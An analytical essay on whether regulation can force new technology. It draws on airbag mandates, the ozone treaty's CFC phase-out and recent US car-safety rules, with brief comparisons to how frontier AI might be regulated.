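Low sales also left NHTSA with little crash data, which made a rule hard to justify, yet without a rule few cars would have airbags. By April 1976, the agency knew of only 89 crashes in which an airbag had gone off, four of them fatal. James Gregory, the agency's departing head, called this lack of data the "Achilles heel" of the proposal, though he still recommended requiring protection for drivers by the 1980 model year.

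That June, William Coleman, the Secretary of Transportation, reopened the question of whether to require passive restraints. The first issue in his notice was whether the federal government should be requiring them at all. In December he found them technologically and economically feasible but suspended the requirement because he expected the public to resist it. He instead proposed a demonstration with up to 500,000 cars.

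| Date | Decision | Front-seat protection due |
|---|---|---|
| July 1969 | Volpe's department gives notice of a rule | January 1972 |
| November 1970 | NHTSA issues the rule | July 1973 |
| March 1971 | NHTSA revises it | August 1973 |
| October 1971 | NHTSA proposes a delay after White House orders | August 1975 |
| 1975 | NHTSA extends the date | August 1976 |
| December 1976 | Coleman suspends the requirement | No date |
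| 1977 | Brock Adams, the next secretary, revives it | 1982 to 1984 models |
| April 1981 | NHTSA delays the first stage | From September 1982 |
| October 1981 | NHTSA repeals the requirement | None |
| July 1984 | Elizabeth Dole, then secretary, restores it | September 1986 to September 1989 |

### The repeal and the Supreme Court

Adams thought the demonstration unnecessary and dropped it within months of taking office. His rule let carmakers choose between airbags and automatic seat belts, which are attached to the door and close around the occupant when the door shuts. NHTSA expected airbags in 60% of new cars. By 1981 the carmakers were planning automatic belts for about 99%, and drivers could easily unhook most of these belts and leave them off for good.

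The rule was a performance standard, and the cheapest way to comply, detachable belts, threatened to defeat its purpose. The Reagan administration, which had taken office that January, concluded that people would detach the belts, that the benefit might be minimal and that the rule was therefore not worth its cost of about $1 billion. NHTSA still thought airbags worked, but it released carmakers from the rule because of how they had chosen to comply.

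State Farm, a car insurer, and the National Association of Independent Insurers challenged the repeal. Insurers had a financial interest in fewer injuries and could afford good lawyers. They won in the D.C. Circuit in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Department of Transportation* (1982), where pediatricians and the auto workers' union filed briefs against the repeal. They won again in the Supreme Court in June 1983.

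The carmakers' association argued that repealing a rule is like declining to make one, which courts hardly review. Justice White rejected this argument. He wrote that an agency repealing a rule is reversing its own earlier judgment, so it has to explain the change and connect the evidence to its decision. All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had failed to do this on airbags. If detachable belts were the problem, the agency could have stopped accepting them and required airbags, but it never discussed that option in its statement.

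The justices divided five to four on the automatic belts. Surveys had found that people in cars with automatic belts wore them more than twice as often as people in cars with ordinary ones. NHTSA had discounted the surveys because the buyers were unusual and the cars had interlocks, and the Court accepted that. But the majority thought the agency had overlooked inertia, because an automatic belt stays in use until someone detaches it, while an ordinary belt has to be fastened on every trip. Between 20 and 50% of motorists wore belts at least some of the time, so this difference might matter a good deal. Justice Rehnquist and three others thought NHTSA had explained itself well enough on this point.

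*State Farm* made it harder, but not impossible, to undo a rule. The Court sent the matter back to NHTSA instead of restoring the requirement, so the agency could have repealed the rule again with better reasons. The insurers could win only because Adams had left a finished rule, with findings on the record, for the agency to contradict. By contrast, when Nixon stopped a rule in 1971 before it took effect, outsiders could not find out why.

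### The escape clause

Elizabeth Dole's rule of July 1984 again required passive restraints of either kind, starting with 10% of each company's new cars in September 1986 and rising through 25% and 40% to 100% in September 1989. The Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition*, defending the rule in court, explains why Dole did not simply require airbags. Her department estimated that airbags would add $320 to the price of a car, while the carmakers said $800. She worried that the public would object and that naming one device would discourage better ones. Instead, a car with an airbag or other non-belt device for the driver counted as one and a half cars toward the company's quota.

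The rule also had an escape clause. If states with two-thirds of the country's population passed seat belt laws that met certain criteria by April 1989, the requirement would disappear, so carmakers had a strong reason to campaign for belt laws. Critics saw the clause as a way around the Supreme Court, but Dole had a reasonable safety argument. When the Australian state of Victoria made belts compulsory, belt use in cities rose to 75%, and in the first nine months deaths of car occupants fell by 24% in cities and 13% in rural areas. A belt law also helps people in old cars, which a rule for new cars can't do. California and other states passed laws that did not meet the criteria, and the clause never took effect.

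By then some buyers wanted airbags. Mercedes was selling them, and the federal government had bought 5,000 Fords with them for its fleet. Insurers offered discounts, and injured people were suing carmakers for leaving airbags out. In 1988 Chrysler began making driver airbags standard in its American cars. Its head, Lee Iacocca, had complained about airbags to Nixon in 1971 and attacked them in his 1984 autobiography. Other companies followed. In 1991 Congress passed a transport law that turned the passive restraint standard into an airbag mandate, according to *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Abeles, Burke and colleagues, 2004). This was largely a codifying mandate, since carmakers were already adopting airbags.

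### What airbags did on the road

In the 1980s, NHTSA forecast that airbags alone would cut deaths among front-seat occupants by 20 to 40%. The agency later measured a 14% reduction among people not wearing belts. A lap and shoulder belt alone prevents about 45% of deaths. Adding an airbag cuts the remaining risk by about 11%, so the two together prevent about 51% of deaths (1 − 0.55 × 0.89).

In 1973, a panel of four General Motors engineers reviewed 706 fatal crashes and judged that airbags alone would have saved 18% of the victims, and that lap and shoulder belts would have saved 31%. An actuary from the insurer Allstate fairly objected that the method was unproven and the sample biased, but the panel's airbag estimate was closer to the truth than the regulator's, even though GM had an interest in delay.

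This complicates the story that industry blocked a good rule. The 1970 rule did not require belts in seats with passive protection, and General Motors built its first 1,000 airbag cars without them. If the rule had taken effect on time as written, drivers who already wore belts would have had their risk cut by 14% instead of 45%. The majority who didn't wear belts would still have clearly benefited from an airbag. In 1977 NHTSA expected passive restraints to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year once every car had them. Even if the true figure was a third of that, a decade of delay led to many preventable deaths.

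Airbags also killed children and short drivers in the 1990s, in minor collisions they would otherwise have survived. A bag that must stop an unbelted man in a 30-mile-an-hour crash has to inflate very quickly, and it hits anyone sitting close to it with great force. NHTSA's investigators eventually attributed nearly 300 deaths to frontal airbags, most of them in cars built before 1998.

General Motors had warned of the danger to children in 1969, saying that an airbag threw back a dummy of a six-year-old with lethal force. In 1972 a researcher working for the company showed that airbags could kill baboons placed too close to them, and the company's engineers reported that slower inflation and porous fabric had solved the problem for dummies of three-year-olds. NHTSA had already said that solutions existed. In 1975 IIHS watched 4,602 children leave shopping malls by car, found only 123 in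 positions where the bag would reach them early, and questioned whether the risk was significant. Supporters of the rule had heard carmakers exaggerate for years, and they seem to have discounted a correct warning.

In 1997 NHTSA changed its test so that carmakers could make airbags less forceful, and in 2000 it required airbags to protect dummies representing small women and children as well as average men. Hollowell, a retired research director at NHTSA, credits a joint effort by government, carmakers, suppliers, insurers and safety groups with solving the problem. Airbags have done far more good than harm. NHTSA's latest estimate, reported by IIHS, is that frontal airbags saved 70,059 lives through 2019, including 4,330 that year.

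### Why the two mandates diverged

Gerard and Lave blame NHTSA's power to postpone its own rule, and add that airbags were no harder or more expensive to adopt than catalytic converters. Lee and colleagues reply that a working prototype does not show that a device is ready, particularly when carmakers and suppliers have to develop it together. They mostly assert, rather than test, that airbags were more difficult than converters.

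The record supports each side for different years. The original deadlines were probably too early for any carmaker to meet. In 1970 carmakers had no proven way to place crash sensors in every model, and Ford had not yet tried airbags in small cars. The crash-test dummy was inadequate, and airbags failed in two public tests as late as 1972. But Coleman found the technology feasible in December 1976, when General Motors had already been selling cars with airbags for two years. The requirement did not begin to take effect until September 1986. Most of that decade of delay came from changes of secretary or president, and little of it from technical difficulty.

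The delays may have caused the supplier problem. At the 1975 hearings, one airbag supplier said it did not expect to produce on any meaningful scale without a federal mandate, because carmakers would not place large orders. Eaton, which had led the field, declined to present. Most of the original suppliers later left the business. Engelhard could contradict Ford over converters because a fixed date assured it of a market, whereas airbag makers would have risked offending the same customers for a market that the government kept postponing.

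The economists Fred Mannering and Clifford Winston argued in 1995 that market demand, rather than regulation, was mainly responsible for the adoption of airbags. They based this on surveys of what people would pay for airbags and how carmakers responded. John Graham, who interviewed many of the participants, had reached a similar view of the late 1980s. Chrysler's decision to make airbags standard supports this view, since Dole's rule would have accepted automatic belts. Airbags also spread across Europe and Australia because customers asked for them.

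Albaum accepts much of this but thinks regulation and the market worked together. He says demand abroad followed good experience with airbags in the United States, where carmakers had to install some kind of passive restraint and found that customers trusted airbags more than automatic belts. This is plausible because once every company had to pay for some kind of restraint, choosing airbags added much less cost than it had for General Motors in 1974.

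Lee and colleagues also offer patents as evidence against the market account. They repeated their emissions analysis on 6,357 safety patents and found that airbag patents rose with spending on safety equipment, which they used as a proxy for how strict the rules were, while seat belt patents did not. This is weak evidence, because spending also rises when carmakers install airbags to please customers. The dates are more interesting, because they match periods when companies had reason to expect that a deadline would hold. After allowing for foreign patenting, American firms' safety patenting was unusually high up to 1972 and again from 1986 to 1990.

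Neither side gives much weight to a difference that was obvious at the time, which is that airbags had a cheaper alternative and catalytic converters did not. In 1976 the department estimated that lap and shoulder belts cost $60 a car and front airbags $190, and that belts would save nearly as many lives if 70% of people wore them. Opponents could therefore argue, often sincerely, that people should just buckle up, whereas no driver could clean the exhaust by taking more care. Airbags also mostly protect the person who pays for them, while exhaust harms everyone else, so Coleman could ask whether government should make people protect themselves.

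Frontier AI is closer to exhaust than to airbags in this respect. But a law that let an agency set the limits and dates would resemble Standard 208, and IIHS still criticizes the agency that ran that standard for its reluctance to act. Legislators could instead write the limits into the statute, as they did in the Clean Air Act. They would then need to know what limits to set, which is harder for AI because it changes much faster than cars did.

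## The case that a substitute must be within reach: ozone-depleting chemicals

Governments also kept changing the deadlines for cutting production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but moved them earlier. They agreed in a treaty, the *Montreal Protocol* (1987), that rich countries would halve their production of the main ones, CFCs, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they agreed to stop production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought that date forward to 1996. Producers had resisted limits for much of the previous two decades.

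People who doubt that law can force invention say the Montreal Protocol worked because replacements were nearly ready and the companies that made CFCs expected to earn more from the new chemicals. The New York Times wrote in 2002 that the treaty succeeded largely because substitutes were "readily available". The economist Scott Barrett reached a similar view from theory. Every country benefits when another cuts pollution, so each would rather leave the expense to others. In Barrett's model, many countries join a treaty only when cutting pollution costs so little that they would have done most of it anyway. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, thought instead that the treaty had moved industry in directions that had seemed impossible two years earlier. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, sets out both views and tests them against patent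 records.

### Easy uses and hard ones

CFCs are molecules of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Refrigerator makers adopted them from 1928 because earlier refrigerants could catch fire or poison people. CFCs were also cheap and stable, and other industries began using them to propel sprays, blow bubbles into plastic foam and clean circuit boards. Their stability also lets them last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs release chlorine there, and that the chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen. The chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. With less ozone overhead, people receive more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts.

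A spray can only needs something to push its contents out, so a hand pump or a cheap flammable gas can replace CFCs. A refrigerant has to evaporate at the right temperature, in a machine designed around it, without harming anyone if it leaks. Foam makers also wanted a gas that behaved much like a CFC. Electronics companies cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113, and the U.S. military, the world's largest buyer of electronics, required CFC solvents, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005).

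Chemists knew where to look for a new refrigerant. Replacing one of the two chlorine atoms in CFC-12 with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, which does much less damage to ozone. Replacing both gives HFC-32, which contains no chlorine. Inventors had patented HCFCs and HFCs as early as the 1930s, and HCFC-22 was already in large-scale production.

### One ban succeeds and another stalls

American companies began removing CFCs from their sprays before any federal rule required it. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using them, and other big brands followed. The federal ban came in 1978. Lee and colleagues count CFC substitutes among the best-known successes of technology-forcing law, and note that the new propellants and pumps were cheaper than what they replaced. But Dugoua points out that cheap alternatives such as pump sprays already existed, and found few patents or articles on new CFC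 substitutes in those years. The spray ban looks more like a rule that followed existing technology, and partly like one that codified what companies were already doing.

In 1980 the EPA proposed to restrict the other uses too. A year earlier, the Rand Corporation had estimated that the United States could cut its CFC use by at most 25% at any price, and a National Academy of Sciences committee had put the limit at 50%. In *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, Parson (2002) observes that supporters of deeper cuts lacked the technical knowledge to rebut industry's claims. DuPont, the world's largest producer, helped organize a lobby against the proposal. The Reagan administration had no interest in pursuing it, and new Academy reports lowered the predicted ozone loss from 16% to 2–4%.

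DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes for CFCs in the late 1970s. It identified several, but they were too toxic or too expensive. Producers expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and they stopped working on substitutes around 1981.

The CFC case is good evidence that a substitute has to be within reach. The government banned CFCs in sprays, which had a cheap alternative, but two years later it could not restrict the uses that had none. A new president and more reassuring science also helped the industry. But companies had given up research into substitutes for those uses because no law would make customers pay for the results. A substitute can stay out of reach for a long time if the government waits for one before it acts and companies wait for a law before they develop one.

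### Why DuPont changed sides

In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. Nobody had predicted it, and scientists disagreed about its cause. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began calculating how further growth in CFC production would affect ozone, and found significant losses under almost every assumption they tried. That September DuPont said it would support an international limit, and the treaty followed a year later. In March 1988 a panel led by NASA reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. Within days, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

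DuPont said it had followed the science, and one of its officials told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect during the week of the 1988 decision. The company knew the evidence, because McFarland sat on the NASA panel. But Falkner points out that the panel's report contained no policy recommendations, and that DuPont could have kept defending the treaty's 50% cut as a reasonable compromise. Hoechst, Germany's largest producer, did not accept an eventual phase-out until December.

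Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, emphasize profit. The spray ban had left American factories with spare capacity, and the inflation-adjusted price of CFCs had not risen for more than a decade. Forecasts put the price of the substitutes at five to ten times that of the two most common CFCs, and few companies had the skill to make them. Customers could bear the higher price because the coolant is a small part of a refrigerator's cost. A DuPont manager explains in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* that companies in this business profit when a product is new and again when it is about to leave the market.

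Profit doesn't explain the timing of DuPont's support, though, because substitutes would have been expensive specialty products in 1981 too, when DuPont stopped working on them. By 1986 an American law had become much more likely. EPA officials were saying that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from building up, and Steed and the director of the industry lobby thought strict domestic rules were inevitable unless companies acted first. DuPont had seen European producers go on selling CFCs for sprays after the American spray ban, while American producers lost about a fifth of the world market. A treaty would bind the Europeans as well, and DuPont's support depended on assurances that they would gain no advantage from it.

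Fear of a domestic law therefore seems to best explain why DuPont changed its position in 1986 and why it wanted a treaty. The ozone hole made such a law likely, and the prospect of profit gave the company a reason to stop fighting. Even then, it wanted 20 to 30 years for the change, while the EPA wanted ten. Regulators benefit greatly when a company expects to gain, but DuPont expected to gain only once it believed that governments would restrict CFCs.

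### Whether the inventions came first

European producers suspected that DuPont had changed sides because it had secretly made a breakthrough. Dugoua's study can be used to check this. It covers 14 molecules that experts of the time considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. Dugoua searched American patents and scientific articles for every name of each molecule and found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles. Because research on many kinds of chemicals was growing, the study compares research on the substitutes with research on 28 hazardous air pollutants, which have similar industrial uses but nothing to do with ozone.

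Until 1987, there were few patents on the substitutes, and the number was not rising. From 1988 to 1992, the average substitute appeared in about 21 more patents a year than the comparison would predict, an increase of almost 400% over its earlier average of 5.4. But this method counts a patent once for each substitute that appears in it, and about 40% of the patents include more than one. Dugoua also counted each patent only once and compared the total with a weighted mix of pollutants chosen to match the substitutes' earlier record. This safer estimate still showed a large increase, of 84 patents a year, or about 135%.

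Monthly patent applications for substitutes rose gradually after the treaty created a market for them, which suggests that companies had not been hiding finished inventions. Several companies were working on the same molecules, so any that had finished inventions would have hurried to patent them. DuPont and its competitor Allied did file a few patents within weeks of the treaty that later inventors cited heavily, so they probably had a head start on some substitutes. But they applied for most of their substitute patents after 1989, and 87% of the companies that patented substitutes after 1987 had never done so before.

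The study can't separate the treaty's effect from that of other events in those years, including the NASA report, DuPont's announcement and the new national laws. Dugoua tested one rival explanation, public pressure, by looking at six substitutes that consumers never came across, and patents increased for nearly all of them too. A patent may also name a substitute without being mainly about it. Even so, the flat patent record before 1987 is hard to reconcile with the claim that substitutes were readily available. Companies had a short list of promising molecules, but they still had to find out whether these were toxic, learn to make them cheaply in bulk and adapt equipment to use them.

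### How the treaty tightened

The first cut was fairly easy because companies could achieve much of it by recycling CFCs, wasting less and replacing them in European sprays. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, which helped persuade companies that the cut would last. Dugoua thinks this modest start made the later bans possible. Barrett's model treats the cost of cutting pollution as fixed. If each cut instead leads companies to find cheaper ways of making the next, a weak treaty that really binds can become a strict one.

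| Agreement | CFCs in rich countries | HCFCs |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half by the end of the 1990s | No limit |
| London, 1990 | None by 2000 | Non-binding goal: none by 2040, or by 2020 if possible |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | None by 1996 | None by 2030 |

Governments relied on expert panels, provided for by the treaty, to decide how fast to phase out the chemicals. About 110 experts from 22 countries prepared the first technology report, in separate groups for refrigeration, foam, solvents, sprays and firefighting chemicals. Most worked for companies that used CFCs. The panel excluded experts from CFC producers until 1990 because negotiators distrusted the producers after years of obstruction. According to Parson, users took part because they already faced a 50% cut and needed help meeting it. The members worked for rival companies or favored different technologies, and they knew enough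 to challenge one another's claims. Parson found that the method failed where companies thought they could still block further limits, or where the panel's judgment could determine whether a particular firm's product succeeded.

The panel called a reduction technically feasible if substitutes or other processes could replace the chemicals without substantially affecting the goods' performance and reliability. By that standard, the United Nations Environment Programme's *Synthesis Report* (1989) concluded that the world could cut CFCs by at least 95% by 2000. The estimate assumed that HCFCs and HFCs would pass safety tests whose final results were at least three years away. So when governments agreed in 1990 to end CFCs, they were counting on chemicals that companies had not finished testing, which makes the agreement closer to technology-forcing than the "readily available" account implies.

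The panel also expected HCFCs and HFCs to replace only about 40% of CFC use, with different products and processes replacing the rest. The electronics industry, for example, had called CFCs essential, and chemical companies had warned that CFC-113, which was used to clean circuit boards, would be the hardest CFC to replace. But in 1988 AT&T and Petroferm announced a naturally derived cleaner that could replace it, and other manufacturers changed their processes so that the boards needed no cleaning. World use of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. As a result, DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Congress also taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and set limits on HCFCs.

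Refrigeration companies worked closely with their chemical suppliers and waited for them to find a substitute. The sector's use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990. American carmakers were so late to switch that the government asked DuPont to make CFCs for an extra year to keep the air conditioners in existing cars running. Yet in 1992 Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to build ten refrigerators that used hydrocarbons instead. Germany's established manufacturers campaigned against the technology before adopting it, and by 1996 it had 90% of the country's household market. An industry's own opinion is evidently a poor guide to whether a substitute is within reach.

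Governments even banned halons, gases used to put out fires, for which UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989) had found no substitute with equivalent properties. The report estimated that careful management could cut halon use by 50 to 60% by 1997, but in 1992 governments agreed to end production in rich countries by 1994. The report had already noted that many uses were not essential and suggested that users could save existing stocks for those that were.

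The treaty allowed exemptions for other hard cases. Under UNEP's *Decision IV/25* (1992), a use counts as essential only if health, safety or the functioning of society depends on it and no feasible alternative is acceptable for health and the environment. Asthma inhalers were an important example, and governments were still considering requests to exempt them for 2014. Such an exemption leaves the deadline in place for everyone else, whereas the EPA's 1973 suspension of the exhaust limits relaxed them for the whole industry.

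### The harm the substitutes did

Production and use of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade. But HFCs, which spare the ozone layer, trap heat. HFC-134a, which carmakers chose for their air conditioners, warms the climate much more than the same amount of carbon dioxide. Governments knew this at the time. UNEP's 1989 report listed the warming effect of each substitute, which was generally well below that of the CFC it would replace. Falkner writes that officials and companies wanted replacements they could use quickly in existing designs, and largely ignored warnings that HCFCs and HFCs might need limits of their own.

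American law required companies to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with safe substitutes, and many chose HFCs, which the EPA had long listed as safe. JD Supra reports that in 2015 the agency moved some HFCs to its list of prohibited substances because of their effect on the climate. In October 2016, the parties to the Montreal Protocol amended the treaty in Kigali, Rwanda, to limit HFCs as well.

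DuPont supported limits on HFCs too. Chemours, a company it spun off in 2015, had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in the next generation of coolants. The Intercept (2018) reported, based on government records, that Chemours sought the EPA's help to promote these coolants and hold off more environmentally friendly alternatives. A company that helps a government replace a harmful product may later resist replacing its own substitute. It was still right to accept HFCs in 1990, because CFCs damaged the ozone layer and warmed the climate more than HFCs did, but it was a mistake to leave HFCs without limits for another quarter of a century.

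### What AI would need

The AI counterpart of a CFC substitute would be a safer system that works about as well, made by a company that would gain if the law required it. In 2023 some researchers thought such a system was a long way off. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single international laboratory to develop advanced AI with understandable workings and predictable limits. They conceded that none of the safer designs they mentioned could compete with "black box" models that had more computing power, and they wanted a worldwide ban on other advanced development to protect the laboratory's work. In the 1980s, by contrast, HFC-134a cooled about as well as a CFC, and its main drawback was its higher price.

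AI companies also have more to lose than DuPont did. CFCs brought in about 2% of DuPont's revenue, so the company could have survived being wrong about the substitutes. A company that sells access to its models has few other sources of revenue. The price of coolant also hardly affected the price of a refrigerator, whereas a model that costs twice as much to run would make almost everything an AI company sells more expensive.

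Smaller changes, such as filtering requests and monitoring models in use, fit the ozone case better, because companies that already do these well could gain from a requirement. A government could start with requirements that most developers can meet and tighten them as methods improve. For a different kind of AI system, researchers would first need something like the chemists' short list, with a few designs that experts agree would probably work and a rough idea of how long they would take to develop. The ozone treaty gave companies a reason to finish developing the substitutes, but chemists had drawn up their list before governments set the deadline.

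## The case that mandates finish what industry has begun: stability control and backup cameras

Carmakers were already installing the equipment required by most of the major car-safety rules that the United States made early this century, so those rules needed no new inventions or substitutes. When NHTSA required electronic stability control in 2007, 29% of the previous year's models had it, and carmakers planned to reach 71% by 2011. When the agency required backup cameras in 2014, they were already standard or optional on 85% of vehicles. On this reading, customers, competition and the fear of lawsuits produce most of the change, and a mandate speeds up the rest.

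### Why NHTSA stopped forcing technology

Mashaw and Harfst trace the change to the courts. Companies could challenge a safety rule before anyone had tried to comply with it, and judges wanted evidence from real roads that the equipment worked. NHTSA could hardly supply that evidence for equipment that few vehicles had. Between 1968 and 1978 it lost six of the ten cases over its rules, including the early airbag case.

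NHTSA's defeat over truck brakes did the most lasting damage. In 1970 the agency announced that heavy vehicles would have to stop from 60 miles an hour within 216 feet without locking their wheels. It expected manufacturers to use antilock brakes, which were then new on the road. NHTSA weakened the requirement several times, but in 1978 a court still found too little evidence that the brakes were reliable. One American manufacturer's output of antilock units fell from about 180,000 a year before the ruling to about 500 by 1984. Companies in Europe and Australia continued to develop the brakes, and NHTSA relied on their experience when it required antilock brakes in the United States in 1995. The agency did not return to roughly the stopping distance it had proposed in 1971 until 2009.

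Mashaw and Harfst use this history to explain why NHTSA became cautious. But it is also evidence against the idea that industry adopts safety technology without a mandate, since American production almost stopped once the rule was gone.

NHTSA turned to recalling defective cars, which courts readily supported, and made few important rules until Congress began ordering it to. It issued eight "major" rules between 2003 and 2013, seven on direct orders from Congress. Officials estimated their combined cost at $3.7 billion to $7.3 billion a year and their benefits at $11.2 billion to $19.1 billion. Mashaw and Harfst conclude that all eight largely codified what carmakers had already done, were doing, had promised to do or could easily do with existing technology. Carmakers did not challenge any of the rules in court.

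The side-impact rule, for example, followed a voluntary commitment to protect people better in such crashes, which the carmakers' trade association and the insurers' institute IIHS announced in December 2003. NHTSA proposed a rule within six months, and Congress then ordered it to make one. The final rule went further than the commitment by covering the front passenger as well as the driver, and the chest and abdomen as well as the head. Mashaw and Harfst doubt that this changed much, since carmakers were already competing to offer more airbags.

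They also calculate from NHTSA's own figures that the standard on seat belts and airbags and a handful of other rules that predate 1974 accounted for about 90% of the lives that safety standards saved in 2012. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the newer rules, because Americans keep their cars for a long time and new equipment can take decades to reach every car on the road.

### What the stability-control rule added

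Electronic stability control automatically brakes individual wheels when a driver is about to lose control. Congress ordered a rule in 2005. NHTSA published its proposal in September 2006 and the final version seven months later, which was fast for an agency that had spent 15 years on airbags. It took its definition of the technology from an engineers' society and based its test on the performance of systems already in 2006 models, so 98% of existing systems passed. It also based the timetable partly on the industry's plans. The proposal would have required stability control in 30% of 2009 models, but NHTSA raised this to 55% after seeing six manufacturers' production plans.

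NHTSA expected stability control to save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every car and light truck had it. It credited the rule with only 1,547 to 2,534 of these, because carmakers already planned to equip 71% of their vehicles. Mashaw and Harfst think even this estimate is too high, because it assumes that without the rule carmakers would have stayed at 71% indefinitely. They estimate that the whole industry would have equipped every vehicle between 2012 and 2015, as Ford had already announced it would do with its own.

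Carmakers planned to expand stability control from 29% of 2006 models to 71% of 2011 models, an average increase of 8.4 percentage points a year. At that rate, it would have reached 100% with the 2015 models. The table compares this rough projection of adoption without the rule with the minimum that the rule required.

| Model year | Without the rule | With the rule | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
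| 2009 | 54.2% | 55% | 0.8 |
| 2010 | 62.6% | 75% | 12.4 |
| 2011 | 71.0% | 95% | 24.0 |
| 2012 | 79.4% | 100% | 20.6 |
| 2013 | 87.8% | 100% | 12.2 |
| 2014 | 96.2% | 100% | 3.8 |
| 2015 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Total | | | 73.8 |

If sales are the same every year, the rule put stability control into extra vehicles equal to about three-quarters of one model year's sales. When new cars steadily replace old ones, one year's new cars save about as many lives over their whole time on the road as the entire fleet saves in a single year. The extra vehicles would therefore save three-quarters of the fleet's annual 5,300 to 9,600 lives, or roughly 3,900 to 7,100, spread over the years they are in use. This is a one-time gain, whereas under NHTSA's method the rule saves some 2,000 lives every year indefinitely. Mashaw and Harfst's word "illusory" still seems too harsh for a cheap rule that may have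 saved several thousand people.

The estimate could be too high or too low. It assumes that without the rule, installation would have kept rising at a steady rate, and that under the rule, carmakers did only the minimum. If they had instead gone from 71% to 100% in 2012 without the rule, the earliest date that Mashaw and Harfst suggest, the gain would shrink to about 37% of a model year. But Congress had ordered the rule before NHTSA collected the carmakers' plans. Some companies may have planned to install stability control because they expected the law to require it, in which case the estimate of the law's effect is too low.

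The rule's effect depends mostly on whether the last few models would have adopted stability control without it. Adoption does sometimes stall. NHTSA noted in 2002 that the share of new passenger vehicles with antilock brakes had stayed at about 63% for several years. The comparison isn't exact, because NHTSA had no reliable evidence that antilock brakes reduced deaths in cars, while the evidence for stability control was strong and a company that left it out risked being sued. But if adoption of stability control had stopped at 90% without the rule, then by 2016 the rule would have put it in as many additional cars as are sold in a full model year, and in another tenth of new cars every year after that.

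### Backup cameras

The law on backup cameras began with a father on Long Island who had backed over his son. He and other parents campaigned for years, and a television program showed 17 children behind an SUV whom the driver could not see. NHTSA resisted, and its head, Jeffrey Runge, told Congress in 2005 that such accidents were relatively rare and that the costs were hard to justify. The Congressional Budget Office put the cost at $350 a car. NHTSA preferred to leave cameras to the market, so that people without children would not have to pay for them.

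Congress passed the law anyway, and it took effect in 2008. NHTSA missed the 2011 deadline for a final rule and postponed it five times. Consumer groups sued, and in 2014 the agency announced the rule one day before a court was due to hear the case.

In the meantime, cameras had spread without a mandate. In 2005 buyers could get a built-in camera on only 5% of cars. By 2014 NHTSA expected that 73% of vehicles would have one by the 2018 model year even without a rule, mainly because drivers liked cameras for parking. The mandate therefore affected about a quarter of new vehicles. Mashaw and Harfst think it was still among the least cost-effective standards NHTSA has ever issued, but they see some benefit in the delay, because by then the rule added little to what carmakers would have spent anyway.

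That is a weak defense of waiting, because as carmakers install more cameras voluntarily, the rule costs less but can also save fewer children. Delay doesn't make the rule better value unless the equipment itself gets cheaper. NHTSA should have required the cameras earlier if they were worth requiring, and the low cost of the final rule hardly justifies it if they were not.

### When NHTSA asked for more

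Automatic emergency braking, which brakes when a car is about to hit something and the driver has not braked, tests the thesis because NHTSA first left it to a voluntary commitment and then demanded far more than the commitment had. In 2016 NHTSA and IIHS persuaded 20 manufacturers, with more than 99% of the American market, to make it standard on nearly all their vehicles. They have now done so. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that the heaviest pickups and vans in the agreement met the last deadline this year. Industry met the commitment without a federal rule, which would have taken longer.

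But the manufacturers had promised little. A system qualified if it could cut a car's speed by 10 miles an hour in a test at either 12 or 25 miles an hour, or by 5 miles an hour in both tests. The great majority of deaths and injuries happen above 25 miles an hour. According to NHTSA's 2024 rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, about 90% of the vehicles built in 2022 had automatic braking, but only about 65% of new vehicles could pass the tests in the agency's ratings program, which were less demanding than those in the new rule.

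In 2021 Congress ordered a standard for automatic emergency braking. Under NHTSA's rule, by September 2029 a car would have to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 50 miles an hour if the driver did nothing, and up to 62 if the driver was also braking. It would also have to detect and avoid pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. NHTSA expected most cars to need only better software and 5% to need a second sensor. It estimated that the rule would cost $354 million a year and prevent 362 deaths and 24,321 injuries annually. The rule falls between codifying existing practice and forcing new technology, since most cars already had the equipment but few, if any, performed this well.

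Carmakers objected that many cars lacked the necessary hardware and that the no-contact requirement was impracticable and would cause needless braking. They asked for up to eight years to redesign their systems. Suppliers disagreed, as they had over catalytic converters. Adasky and Luminar, which make sensors, said that current technology could meet the requirement, while the larger parts makers ZF, Aptiv and Hyundai Mobis thought it could not.

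*The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes what followed. The carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to reconsider, and in November 2024 the agency made only small changes. The association's president called this "a disastrous decision", and the association sued in January 2025. Consumer Reports replied, in *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule*, that NHTSA had shown that the standard was feasible and had given carmakers five years to meet it. The Trump administration, which took office three days after the association sued, asked the court in February to pause the case while it reviewed the rule. The pause was still in effect as of April 2026.

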